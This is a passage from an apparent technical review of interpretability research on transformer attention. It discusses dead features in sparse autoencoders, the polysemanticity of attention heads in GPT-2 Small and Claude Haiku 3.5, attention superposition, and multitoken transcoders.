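Wang and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens. Dead features tend to stay dead because a feature with zero activation has no effect on the reconstruction, so training provides no signal for improving its weights.

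In the Llama Scope SAEs, dead features were most common where the activations had low effective rank: the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers. Wang and colleagues then trained their own SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of dead features in dictionaries of 32,768 features, with 32, 64 or 128 active per token.

| Activation | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 64 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
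|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The difference between the two sites is very large. Within each site, however, effective rank is a poor predictor of how many features are dead, so something else must contribute. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, but at an L0 of 32, 46% of features are dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. At an L0 of 128, the attention output of layer 23 has more dead features than that of layer 15, even though its effective rank is higher.

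### Active Subspace Initialization

SAE training usually starts from random directions, which cover all 4,096 dimensions equally. If the activations vary mostly within a smaller subspace, much of each starting direction is wasted. Active Subspace Initialization (ASI), the remedy of Wang and colleagues, changes only the starting point:

1. Take a sample of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions of greatest variation.
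3. Keep the strongest of these, 768 out of 4,096 in most of the experiments. They span the active subspace.
4. Draw random decoder directions as usual, then project each one onto the active subspace, which removes the part lying outside it.
5. Set the encoder weights equal to the decoder weights and train normally.

After that, nothing keeps the features in the subspace. A random direction has on average 768/4,096, or 19%, of its squared length inside the subspace. A direction of the same length lying entirely inside would typically have a dot product about 2.3 times as large with an activation in the subspace. In an ordinary SAE, the first entries to turn towards the active subspace might therefore take most of the places in the top k and keep the rest out. This is only a plausible explanation, but it would account for why starting every entry in the subspace helps.

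The usual alternative is AuxK, an extra loss term that Gao and colleagues introduced. It trains dead features to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave. The next table compares the methods on the attention output of layer 15, with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50. Results are averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Dead features | Normalised error | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
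| Ordinary TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| TopK with AuxK | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| TopK with ASI | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

ASI kept almost half of the dictionary from dying, but the error fell by only 5%. By this measure, dead features do less harm than their number suggests. Feature quality did not change noticeably. In a blind rating of 50 features from each SAE, 31 from the SAE trained with ASI showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 30 from the SAE trained without it.

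With a million features, 87% were dead under ordinary training. ASI alone left many dead, so Wang and colleagues combined it with a different optimiser, SparseAdam. The standard optimiser, Adam, sets the size of each update from running averages of past gradients. If a feature has been inactive for a long time, these averages are out of date, so when it next activates, the update may be far too large and make it inactive again. SparseAdam updates a feature's weights and averages only when the feature is active. Together, ASI and SparseAdam reduced dead features to below 1% and gave the lowest reconstruction error of any method at that size.

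At the largest sizes, AuxK left fewer dead features than ASI alone but reconstructed the activations less well. AuxK also had the highest error for a given number of live features. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features AuxK revives add little to reconstruction. Their results are consistent with this, but they compared separately trained SAEs and did not test how much worse reconstruction gets when the revived features are removed from a single SAE. The conclusion also depends on dictionary size, since at 32,768 features AuxK achieved two thirds of the improvement that ASI did. Either way, a low count of dead features is poor evidence that the live ones are useful.

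In one control for ASI, starting from a random subspace of the same size made every measure worse, so confining the features to fewer dimensions isn't enough. In another, ASI made little difference on the residual stream, where the effective rank is high.

ASI also fails with some common training schedules. When training starts with many active features and gradually reduces the number, as it did for Llama Scope, the features drift out of the active subspace early on and the benefit disappears. The recommended fix is to train on a lower-dimensional version of the data until the SAE is sparse enough, then return to the full space.

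In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues call low rank "a key cause" of dead features, but they acknowledge elsewhere that the causal mechanism is unresolved. Competition between features or the dynamics of training could be responsible. The success of ASI shows that the starting directions matter, but not that low rank makes ordinary starting directions bad.

### Outliers and off-centre means

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a different explanation. The same SAE recipe left almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72% of features were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure. They trace the difference to activation dimensions whose values are large and nearly constant across all inputs.

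Write μ for the average activation. Before training, when the offsets are normally zero, a feature's dot product with an activation x splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets about +10 from it every time and fires on every input, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

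Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem as

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. This leads to a prediction for the share of features that are dead before training starts. Across random features, the constant part has a typical size proportional to ‖μ‖, and the varying part has a typical size proportional to ‖σ‖. In 100,000 samples, the varying part should peak at about 4.26 times its typical size. A feature is dead if its constant part is too negative for even that peak to lift it above zero, so

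share always negative ≈ Φ(−4.26/γ)

Here Φ(t) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below t. The predicted share of features that never fire is practically zero for γ = 1 and 20% for γ = 5, and it can never exceed 50%. TopK raises this share, because a feature with a positive total can still be excluded by features with larger constant parts. With 64 active features out of 8,192 and γ = 5, a similar formula predicts that 94% never reach the top 64.

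Across 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genome models, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features at the start was 0.82 for features that are always negative and 0.89 for those that lose the competition.

Training can fix this by moving the SAE's offset towards μ, but this takes a very long time when μ is large. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps. AuxK doesn't help features whose totals are always negative, because it also sets negative values to zero.

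The remedy is to start the offset at the centre of the activations, which reduced the initial share of dead features from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. The average is sometimes a bad choice of centre because a few extreme tokens can pull it away from the other activations. On one layer of the language model ModernBERT-Large, centring on the average raised the share of dead features from 35% to 88%, while centring on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the activations) reduced it to zero. SAE developers have not all centred the offset. Bricken and colleagues did, but the Gemma Scope SAEs started with offsets of zero.

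Reviving features helped more here than in the attention outputs. On the protein model ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an ordinary SAE with 8,192 features.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Low rank and off-centre means could both cause dead features, and Simon and colleagues treat low rank as a separate cause. On the genome model Evo1, 73% of features were still dead at the start after centring. Only 4 of its 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, so only features aligned with those few can compete. Rescaling all directions to equal variance eliminated the dead features, but it also changed the error that the SAE minimises, much as W_O does.

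Simon and colleagues found that centring was insufficient only when the effective rank was below about 2% of the dimension. Attention outputs seem to be far above that, at about 60%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Simon and colleagues compute effective rank from variances instead of standard deviations, which gives 1.7 instead of 3.0 for the example with singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that low rank alone doesn't kill most features of attention outputs at the start of training, though it could do so later.

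Off-centre means could be one reason features never fire, because the SAEs of Wang and colleagues started with offsets of zero. ASI might work partly by removing the effect of the mean. A dimension with a large, nearly constant value has little variance, so ASI tends to leave it out of the starting directions. The random-subspace control doesn't rule this out, since a random subspace keeps about the same share of the mean as of the variation.

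However, AuxK revived nearly all the dead features in attention outputs at 32,768 entries, which it should not be able to do if γ were very high. The result is still consistent with a moderate γ. Neither group measured γ on attention outputs; Simon and colleagues worked with the residual stream.

Measuring γ would take little compute, starting with the layers that have similar effective ranks but different numbers of dead features. A more decisive experiment would train four SAEs on the same attention output, with and without centring and with and without ASI. If centring alone revived most of the dead features, the mean would be the cause. If they stayed dead until ASI was added, the cause would more likely be low rank. One could also alter the activations to vary γ and the effective rank separately. Adding a constant vector to every attention output raises γ without changing the effective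 rank, while shrinking some directions and rescaling the mean to keep γ fixed changes the effective rank.

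## What the features show about the jobs of individual heads

Kissane and colleagues used their weight-based head shares to survey all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they took the ten features with the highest share. Robert Krzyzanowski, a member of the team, read these features' dashboards and noted which features seemed to belong together.

### The survey of 144 heads

In layers 0 to 3, most of these features concern syntax, such as a single token or a common pair of tokens. The top six features of head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1) are all variants of "of". From layer 4 onwards, the features concern larger patterns. Head 8.5 has features for compound phrases such as "either A or B", and head 7.9 has features for phrases that introduce a reason, such as "just because". Layer 9 has some of the most abstract features, and layer 11 mostly returns to grammatical adjustments and common word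 pairs. The trend is loose, since simple features such as URL completion persist in late layers. Layers 5 and 6 were hard to interpret, except for their induction heads.

The survey identified several heads that earlier work had described. All ten features of head 4.11 fit a head that attends to the previous token. Nine of the ten for head 0.5, and eight of the ten for head 3.0, fit a duplicate-token head, which detects that the current token has appeared before. Krzyzanowski mostly did not know in advance which heads other researchers had studied, so expectation probably didn't produce these matches. The survey also found new candidates, such as head 8.1, which seems to copy prepositions from earlier in the text.

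Krzyzanowski then judged how many jobs each head's ten features suggested.

| Verdict on the ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

Only the 14 heads in the first row are candidates for having a single job. Kissane and colleagues estimate from the other 130 that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic, meaning that they perform at least two different tasks. The figure would be 85% under a looser standard that also counted the eight heads with one or two exceptions as having one job.

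He and colleagues cite the survey as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of heads, which differs from the survey's finding. Head 0.5 falls outside the 14 because one of its ten features doesn't fit, yet its main job is clear. The four heads in the third row have two clear jobs each.

Other work suggests that most heads have at least one pattern that can be described. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reports that GPT-4o found a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and in 20% to 60% of heads in the early and last layers. The patterns include capitalizing a word ("water" to "Water") and moving to a longer unit of time (day to month, or year to decade). When people checked GPT-4o's judgments of whether a pattern existed, 80% were correct. These results are compatible with the survey,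 because a head with one describable pattern may have others.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

Getting from the dashboards to the 90% figure takes three assumptions:

1. The weight-based share picks out the features that a head mainly carries.
2. Ten features are enough to show what the head does.
3. Features that look unrelated to a person serve unrelated functions in the model.

The first is doubtful because the share measures how much a feature depends on a head, not how much of the head's work the feature accounts for. Take a layer with two heads. Feature A has a slice of length 0.95 in head 1 and is active on one token in 10,000. Feature B has a slice of length 0.5 in head 1 and is active on one token in ten, at the same strength. Head 1 has a share of 75% in A and 37% in B, so A ranks higher. But averaged over all tokens, head 1 contributes over 500 times as much through B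 as through A.

The ranking also favours features that depend on a single head. If a head mostly acts together with other heads, its top ten features may show only its minor roles. Kissane and colleagues favoured single-head features deliberately and acknowledge what this misses. On the heads where they compared the ranking with one based on DFA, the two mostly agreed, but the top features for head 8.5 differed. They recommend DFA to anyone who repeats the survey.

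A head's top ten features can show that it has more than one job, since one unrelated feature is enough, but they can't show that it has only one. Each layer's dictionary has over 2,000 entries per head, so ten is a tiny sample. If a tenth of a head's features belonged to a second job, a random draw of ten would include none of them 35% of the time (0.9^10). The top ten are also chosen by sorting rather than at random, which could hide a less prominent job completely.

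A few features can give an incomplete picture of what a head does. A successor head, for example, turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". *Successor Heads* (2023) examined the texts where one of these heads mattered most for predicting the next word and found that it also completed acronyms, which someone who saw only its number and weekday features would have missed.

Kissane and colleagues argue that the 90% is a lower bound, since some of the 14 candidates may have jobs that don't show up in their top ten features. But it is a lower bound only if a head with one job never looks varied, and they admit that the SAE may have learned some misleading features. Features with no clear pattern could also make a one-job head look varied, if Krzyzanowski counted them as unrelated. In layer 8, the raters could interpret only 60% of a random sample of features. If the top features were no clearer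 than that sample, less than 1% of one-job heads in that layer would have ten interpretable features. Under the same assumption, using each layer's own rate, only about a quarter of one-job heads across all 12 layers would have ten interpretable features.

This can't explain the whole result. In layers 0, 2 and 4, the raters could interpret 97% of features. If each of the 36 heads in those layers had one job, about 26 should have passed, but only 14 passed in the entire model. The calculation is rough, because the rates come from small samples and the features' interpretability may not be independent, but it suggests that many early heads have more than one job.

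### Removing head 10.2

The top features of head 10.2 suggest that it has two jobs, copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completing web addresses, such as the string of letters and digits after "pic.twitter.com/". Kissane and colleagues also checked this without using an SAE. They made artificial prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, removing head 10.2 affected the loss more than removing any other head in the layer.

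This confirms that the head takes part in both tasks, as its features had suggested. But the experiment has no third task as a control, and a head that helps with almost any text could also rank first among the heads on both. Each task also requires the model to continue a short code, so the head may do one thing that serves both.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that removing a head can reveal little about its job. Quirke scored heads by the damage their removal did to one type of prompt, minus the largest damage to any other type. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on arithmetic with clock times, and by at most 0.486 on other prompts. The leading head in this set looked like a good candidate for selecting the operation, because information about the task was readable from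 its output and restoring that output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

Quirke then tested whether the head carried the instruction to add by inserting its output from a time-addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the inserted output came from another subtraction prompt. The head therefore seems to have carried general context rather than the operation. Removing head 10.2 similarly shows that two tasks depend on it, but not what it does for either.

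### Two induction heads in one layer

Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are in the same layer and both perform induction. Their top features suggest why a model would need both. Those of head 5.1 tend to activate when at least two tokens match an earlier passage. For example, if a text contains "New York Times", a later "New York" matches on two tokens, while a later "old York" matches on only one.

To test this, Kissane and colleagues used random token sequences with repeated stretches of different lengths. They measured the induction score, a head's average attention to the token that induction would predict. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with two or more. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one.

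They then found long matches in ordinary text and replaced one of the repeated tokens with a random one, so that only a single token still matched. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The direct contribution of head 5.1 to the logit of the correct next token rises sharply with longer matches, while that of head 5.5 stays roughly constant. In a random sample of text, strong attention from head 5.1 was mostly due to long matches, and strong attention from head 5.5 was mostly due to short ones.

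This is the survey's best result. The features suggested a distinction between the two heads, and four tests on the model itself supported it. Both heads copy what followed an earlier match, so the result isn't evidence that either is polysemantic. The experiments make the description of each head more exact.

Olah, who co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, explains the difference in a comment on another study of induction heads. Suppose a researcher thinks a neuron detects golden retrievers, but it actually detects floppy ears on several breeds of dog. The researcher's theory was wrong, but the neuron still does only one thing. Researchers could likewise overcount polysemantic heads if features that look unrelated are all cases of one job that nobody has described correctly.

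### A head with three jobs

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents one head that clearly seems to do several jobs and another that may only appear to do so. HeadVis is an interactive tool that shows where a head attends across a large sample of text, and which features contribute to its attention scores and output. The researchers used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model.

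Earlier work had found an early-layer head that helps compute the width of the current line by attending from one newline to a previous one. Luger and colleagues found that this head has two other behaviours on ordinary text. The tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also often attends from the end of a split word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The three behaviours account for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

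A head could still process tokens that look different to a person in the same way. To check for this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the behaviours formed separate clusters. The researchers treat PCA as a way to generate hypotheses, because a direction with a lot of variation may have no effect on the attention score. Together, the PCA results and the token patterns make them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

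A name for a head's behaviour doesn't fully describe it. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, even though the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. That limit wasn't apparent from the attention patterns or the features.

Having several jobs may also matter less for a head than for a neuron. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell which of its meanings applies. A head can write along many directions, for example one for years and another for newlines, so later layers could tell the two apart using only that head's output. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head does this.

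### A head that may have only one

Earlier work had also described an answer-selection head in the same model. This head finds the correct option in a multiple-choice question and copies its label. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It also responded to other kinds of text, including sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers. Different features were active in each case, and the query-side multiple-choice feature never occurred together with the key-side sentiment feature. By the standards of the GPT-2 Small survey, the head would appear to have several jobs.

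PCA showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. In the examples Luger and colleagues examined more closely, the head always copied content from the token it attended to. Its attention to that token came from a match between a feature for "this content is relevant" and a feature for "about to produce that content". They therefore suspect that the head has a single general job of helping the model repeat something from the context by identifying what the model is about to mention.

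The head's key weights support this. Features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the key weights map them close together. For example, suppose "correct answer" is (1, 0), "relevant sentiment" is (0, 1), and the key weights add the two numbers. Both features then give a key of 1, so the head's attention can't distinguish them. For the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature after this mapping are all about years.

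Luger and colleagues aren't fully convinced that the answer-selection head has one job. They examined only a handful of examples this way, and their description of the job, "repeating something relevant", is too loose to test because it could cover much of what attention heads do. With a precise description, they could check every example in a dataset for exceptions.

Even so, the case weakens the assumption that features which look unrelated serve unrelated functions. An SAE makes the problem worse because it can split copying into a separate feature for each word, as it did with "board". A rater will group these features if the job has a familiar name, such as induction, but may see them as a random assortment if nobody has named it.

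Head 5.10 in GPT-2 Small may be an example. All ten of its top features respond to the topic of a passage and promote related words. Krzyzanowski classed the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say it could plausibly be a general context head. Because the count includes cases like this, the 90% can't be a lower bound. Many heads probably do several jobs, but the percentage depends heavily on how broadly one defines a job.

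### Splitting a head

Luger and colleagues suggest a more direct test of whether a head is polysemantic. For the line-width head, they would find weights for three new heads that each perform one of the behaviours, then check that the three together reproduce the original head's output. They have not done this yet.

The new heads would have to keep the behaviours separate as well as reproduce the output, so the year head, for example, would contribute nothing at newlines. Reproducing the output alone would not be enough, because any head with 64 value dimensions is exactly equal to 64 heads that share its attention pattern and carry one dimension each, whatever its jobs are. The softmax complicates the separation because it would give each new head a full unit of attention, whereas the original head divides one unit among all its jobs. When a new head's job doesn't arise, its attention would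 have to go somewhere that doesn't affect the output.

Previous-token heads would be a useful test case. From a casual look at their behaviour, Olah thinks they are an even clearer example than induction heads of heads that typically do one thing. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examined a head in Pythia-160M that an earlier paper had called a previous-token head, and found that in 150 examples of varied text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

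A head that attends to other tokens doesn't necessarily have a second job, because it must attend somewhere even when it has nothing to move. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) finds that programs that attend mainly to the first token approximate many heads in GPT-2 well. To establish that a head has a second job, one has to show that its remaining attention follows a pattern of its own.

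Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found such a pattern in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. One of its heads places about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The researchers split the model's weight matrices into simple pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few on any input. Each attention score is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of query and key pieces.

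One pair of query and key pieces produces the attention to recent tokens, and removing its term destroys that attention. Another pair raises attention to punctuation, newlines and similar boundaries, and its key piece matters on only 16% of tokens. The two behaviours are therefore separable in the weights, although both pairs use the same query piece. This separation comes close to the test that Luger and colleagues propose, but it doesn't divide one head into several smaller ones, because the same pieces also act in other heads of the layer.

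## Features spread over several heads or layers

An attention head can do several jobs, and a single job can be split across heads. When a job is split, the output of any one head shows only part of what the layer is doing.

He and colleagues use the term "attention unit" for a piece of attention computation that attends between certain pairs of tokens, reads something interpretable at one and writes something interpretable at the other. They define attention superposition as the case where one unit involves several heads and one head takes part in several units.

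A polysemantic head meets only the second condition. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, would still have its three jobs if no other head contributed to any of them, and its output would then show each job in full.

Redundant heads can each produce the same effect on their own, so removing one only weakens it. If two heads both add 2 to the logit of "board", removing one leaves an increase of 2 instead of 4. Redundancy is common. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes work in which researchers could remove 70% to 90% of the heads in the language model BERT with minimal loss. If heads are in superposition, however, each may also write errors that the others cancel, so removing one can leave a wrong answer instead of a weaker one.

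In ordinary superposition, a vector represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction. For example, a single head's 64-dimensional z can represent 200 features, but they all share one attention pattern. In attention superposition, the attention patterns overlap as well.

### Five attention units in two heads

The idea that a feature can be spread over several heads came from toy models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes one-layer transformers trained on skip-trigrams, such as the earlier "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which one head can't learn together without errors. When the data contained more of these conflicting patterns than the model had heads, each pattern involved at least two heads.

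Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how two heads can solve the task. One head attends to the current word and always promotes its continuation, as if "keep" had appeared earlier. If "keep" did appear, the other head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current word and cancels the first head's output. Together the heads compute an if-statement, and the researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right name for it.

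*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a different kind of sharing, in a task where the right answer depends on two earlier numbers, such as 3 and 4. One head attends to the 3 and promotes several answers that fit a 3, while the other does the same for the 4. The correct answer is the only one that both heads promote. But a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve this task, so the task doesn't require sharing.

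In January 2024, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly of Anthropic published a cleaner model. They generated five attention units, each with a sparse attention pattern and a sparse OV circuit. The model had to use two heads to reproduce the sum of the five units' outputs, passed through a ReLU. It received the five attention patterns and learned to mix them into two, using the same mixing weights for the OV circuits.

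Each unit i therefore has an arrow mᵢ with two numbers, its weights in head 1 and head 2. Multiplying out the two heads gives

output before the ReLU = sum over units i and j of (mᵢ·mⱼ) × (what OV circuit j writes from the tokens unit i attends to)

If every arrow has length 1, the terms with i = j add up to the right answer. The other terms are errors whose size depends on the dot product between two arrows. Only two arrows can be mutually perpendicular in two dimensions, so five units must interfere. The trained arrows formed a pattern much like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where features share dimensions in the same way.

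Suppose the arrows are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, and unit 1 points along head 1's axis. Only unit 2 is attending to anything, and each OV circuit would add 1 to an output of its own. The heads then write the following (totals may differ slightly because of rounding):

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
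| Head 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −0.90 |
| Both heads | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| After the ReLU | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

The total is correct for output 2, and the ReLU removes the two largest errors. But head 1 alone promotes output 1 most strongly.

The researchers tended to see superposition only when the OV circuits were sparse. A likely reason is that sparse circuits write to different outputs, so most errors land where the answer should be zero and the ReLU can remove the negative ones. With dense circuits, the errors mix with the correct values.

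Sharing is easier in this model than in a real transformer because the model is given its attention patterns and can mix them with negative weights. A real head has to compute its own pattern, and the softmax makes every attention weight positive. The result shows that sharing heads can be beneficial, but not that language models do it.

### Multitoken transcoders

In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported evidence from an 18-layer language model. They describe the results as preliminary.

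Their main tool was the multitoken transcoder (MTC). It does for an attention layer what a transcoder does for an MLP, which requires moving features between tokens:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each source token and calculates how active each feature is there, as an SAE's encoder does.
2. Each feature has a learned list of weights, called its head loadings, with one weight per head. The MTC uses them to mix the layer's real attention patterns into one pattern for that feature, which carries the feature's activation to the destination tokens.
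3. A decoder at each destination multiplies the activation that arrives by the feature's output direction and adds up the results for all features.

For feature i, source token j and destination token t, the activation that arrives is

gᵢ(t) = sum over source tokens j of (mᵢ₁a₁(t, j) + mᵢ₂a₂(t, j) + …) × fᵢ(j)

Here a₁(t, j) is head 1's attention weight from t to j, mᵢ₁ is the feature's loading on head 1, and fᵢ(j) is its activation at j. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on one source token and is inactive elsewhere. Head 1 attends to that token with a weight of 0.6 and head 2 with a weight of 0.2. If the feature's loadings on the two heads are 1 and −0.5, the mixed weight is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the activation that reaches t is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

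The mix can also include a pattern in which every token attends only to itself. This lets a feature act as an MLP would, which is useful when the MTC predicts the whole residual stream after the layer. The training loss combines the squared error, an L1 penalty on the encoder's activations, and a penalty on negative values before the ReLU. The second penalty prevents dead features.

Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that is about to be negated, and its output changes sign once the negation appears. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often had almost identical loadings. Many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. No single head could produce this pattern, and the researchers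 don't know its purpose.

MTCs have some practical advantages over SAEs trained on attention outputs. Each MTC feature has fixed loadings, whereas the heads behind an SAE feature vary from prompt to prompt. Researchers can also see where an MTC feature is active at both the source and the destination. However, training an MTC requires whole passages, while an SAE can learn from one token position at a time.

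Jermyn and colleagues tested for attention superposition by training a second kind of MTC that limited each feature to one head. At the same reconstruction error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features as the first kind. Its features also looked worse and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers took these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

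### One dictionary for two layers

The same group then looked for features shared between layers. They trained SAEs on the concatenated value vectors of all the heads, as Kissane and colleagues did with z.

Jermyn and colleagues chose layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of layer 4, one on those of layer 10, and one on both joined together. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined to reach the same normalised error. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. They consider this significant evidence of attention representations that span layers.

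Half is the most that merging features can save. If the two separate SAEs each need 10 active features, a joint SAE needs at least 10 to describe each layer as well as they do. Reaching that minimum would mean that almost every active feature is useful for both layers, even though they are six layers apart.

Part of the gain may come from how the researchers combined the two separate SAEs' errors. They added the errors and divided by √2. If normalised error is squared error divided by variance, as is usual, and both layers have the same variance, they should have divided by 2. Dividing by √2 gives two SAEs with errors of 0.2 each a combined error of 0.28 instead of 0.2. A different normalisation could justify the √2. Even with the usual normalisation, the √2 would explain the whole difference of 0.3 only if the separate SAEs had errors of about 0.72 each.

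### Could correlated heads produce the same gain?

Features that persist in the residual stream probably explain some of the drop in active features when a joint SAE replaces separate SAEs on two layers' value vectors. A value vector is a linear function of the residual stream at its token. If the stream contains the feature "this token is 'board'" at both layer 4 and layer 10, heads in both layers can read it, so it appears in both sets of value vectors. The feature adds two to the total count with separate SAEs but only one with a joint SAE. If all 10 active features in each layer persist like this, the count falls from 20 to 10 even though the two layers compute nothing together.

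Different layers might move the feature to different positions. A head in layer 4 might carry "board" to a later "black", while a head in layer 10 carries it to the end of the sentence. Value vectors don't depend on the attention weights applied to them, so an SAE trained on them can't show whether two heads are parts of one attention unit.

Research on the residual stream supports this explanation. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder, a joint dictionary for several layers, on all the layers of an 18-layer model. It needed far fewer active features than 18 separate SAEs combined. They attribute the advantage to redundant, linearly correlated structure across layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports that individual features tend to be active at several layers over a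 large sample of tokens.

Lindsey and colleagues distinguish features that simply persist across layers from cross-layer superposition, in which two layers each compute part of a feature, almost as if they ran in parallel. They found that many features build up gradually over several layers. Cross-layer superposition could explain this, but so could one layer producing a feature and the next amplifying it. They think analysing the circuits would be the best way to decide between these explanations. The direction of most features also drifted considerably from layer to layer, which simple persistence doesn't explain.

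A useful control for the value vectors, which Jermyn and colleagues don't report, would be to replace every head's W_V with a random matrix of the same size, apply it to the real residual streams, and train the same three SAEs. If the joint SAE still needed half as many features, the reduction would come from the residual stream and would not be evidence about the heads.

Correlation could also explain part of the MTC result. Suppose two redundant heads attend to the same token and copy the same information from it. An ordinary MTC can describe this with one feature that has a loading on each head. An MTC restricted to one head per feature needs two features, even though either head alone could copy the information. Groups of two to four redundant heads would therefore produce the observed two- to fourfold increase in the number of features.

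Redundancy alone doesn't explain why the restricted features linked unrelated tokens. Those links would make sense if each head's pattern mixes several units, but polysemantic heads would have the same effect. A layer whose heads are both redundant and polysemantic might produce the entire result. Such a layer would arguably fit the definition of He and colleagues, but its heads wouldn't need one another to cancel errors, whereas the heads in the toy model do. There is good evidence that useful features often involve several heads, but much weaker evidence that those heads divide a computation between them.

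### How many dimensions a unit moves

A unit's OV dimension is the number of directions it can move. A head that promotes "mind" after "keep … in" needs only one direction, while a head that copies any word needs many, because different words need different vectors. One might expect real units to be either one-dimensional or high-dimensional.

An MTC feature can move only one dimension, so a unit with many dimensions should appear as a cluster of features with the same head loadings but different output directions. Jermyn and colleagues grouped the loadings with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, and tried a wide range of cluster counts.

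Some clusters had a clear theme, such as induction in code, predicting delimiters, or tracking position in a sentence. The cluster sizes followed a power law, with many small clusters and progressively fewer large ones, rather than falling into two groups. The researchers concluded that attention units have no preferred OV dimension.

Limiting each MTC to one layer may have made the result less clear, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the two-layer SAE and got similar clusters.

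Cluster size is an imperfect measure of dimension. Two unrelated one-dimensional units that use the same head have the same loadings, so they end up in one cluster. A dictionary can also split one direction into several similar features, so a cluster of 50 features may span far fewer than 50 dimensions. Both effects could make two distinct groups look like a smooth curve. The analysis doesn't support the two-group theory, but it doesn't rule it out.

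The repeat with the two-layer SAE has a further weakness. An SAE has no head loadings, so the researchers used the length of each feature's decoder slice for each head. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, show that such lengths can be misleading. They trained crosscoders on the residual stream at eight layers and measured each feature's spread in two ways. The first used the decoder lengths:

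spread = (sum of the lengths at all layers) ÷ (the largest length)

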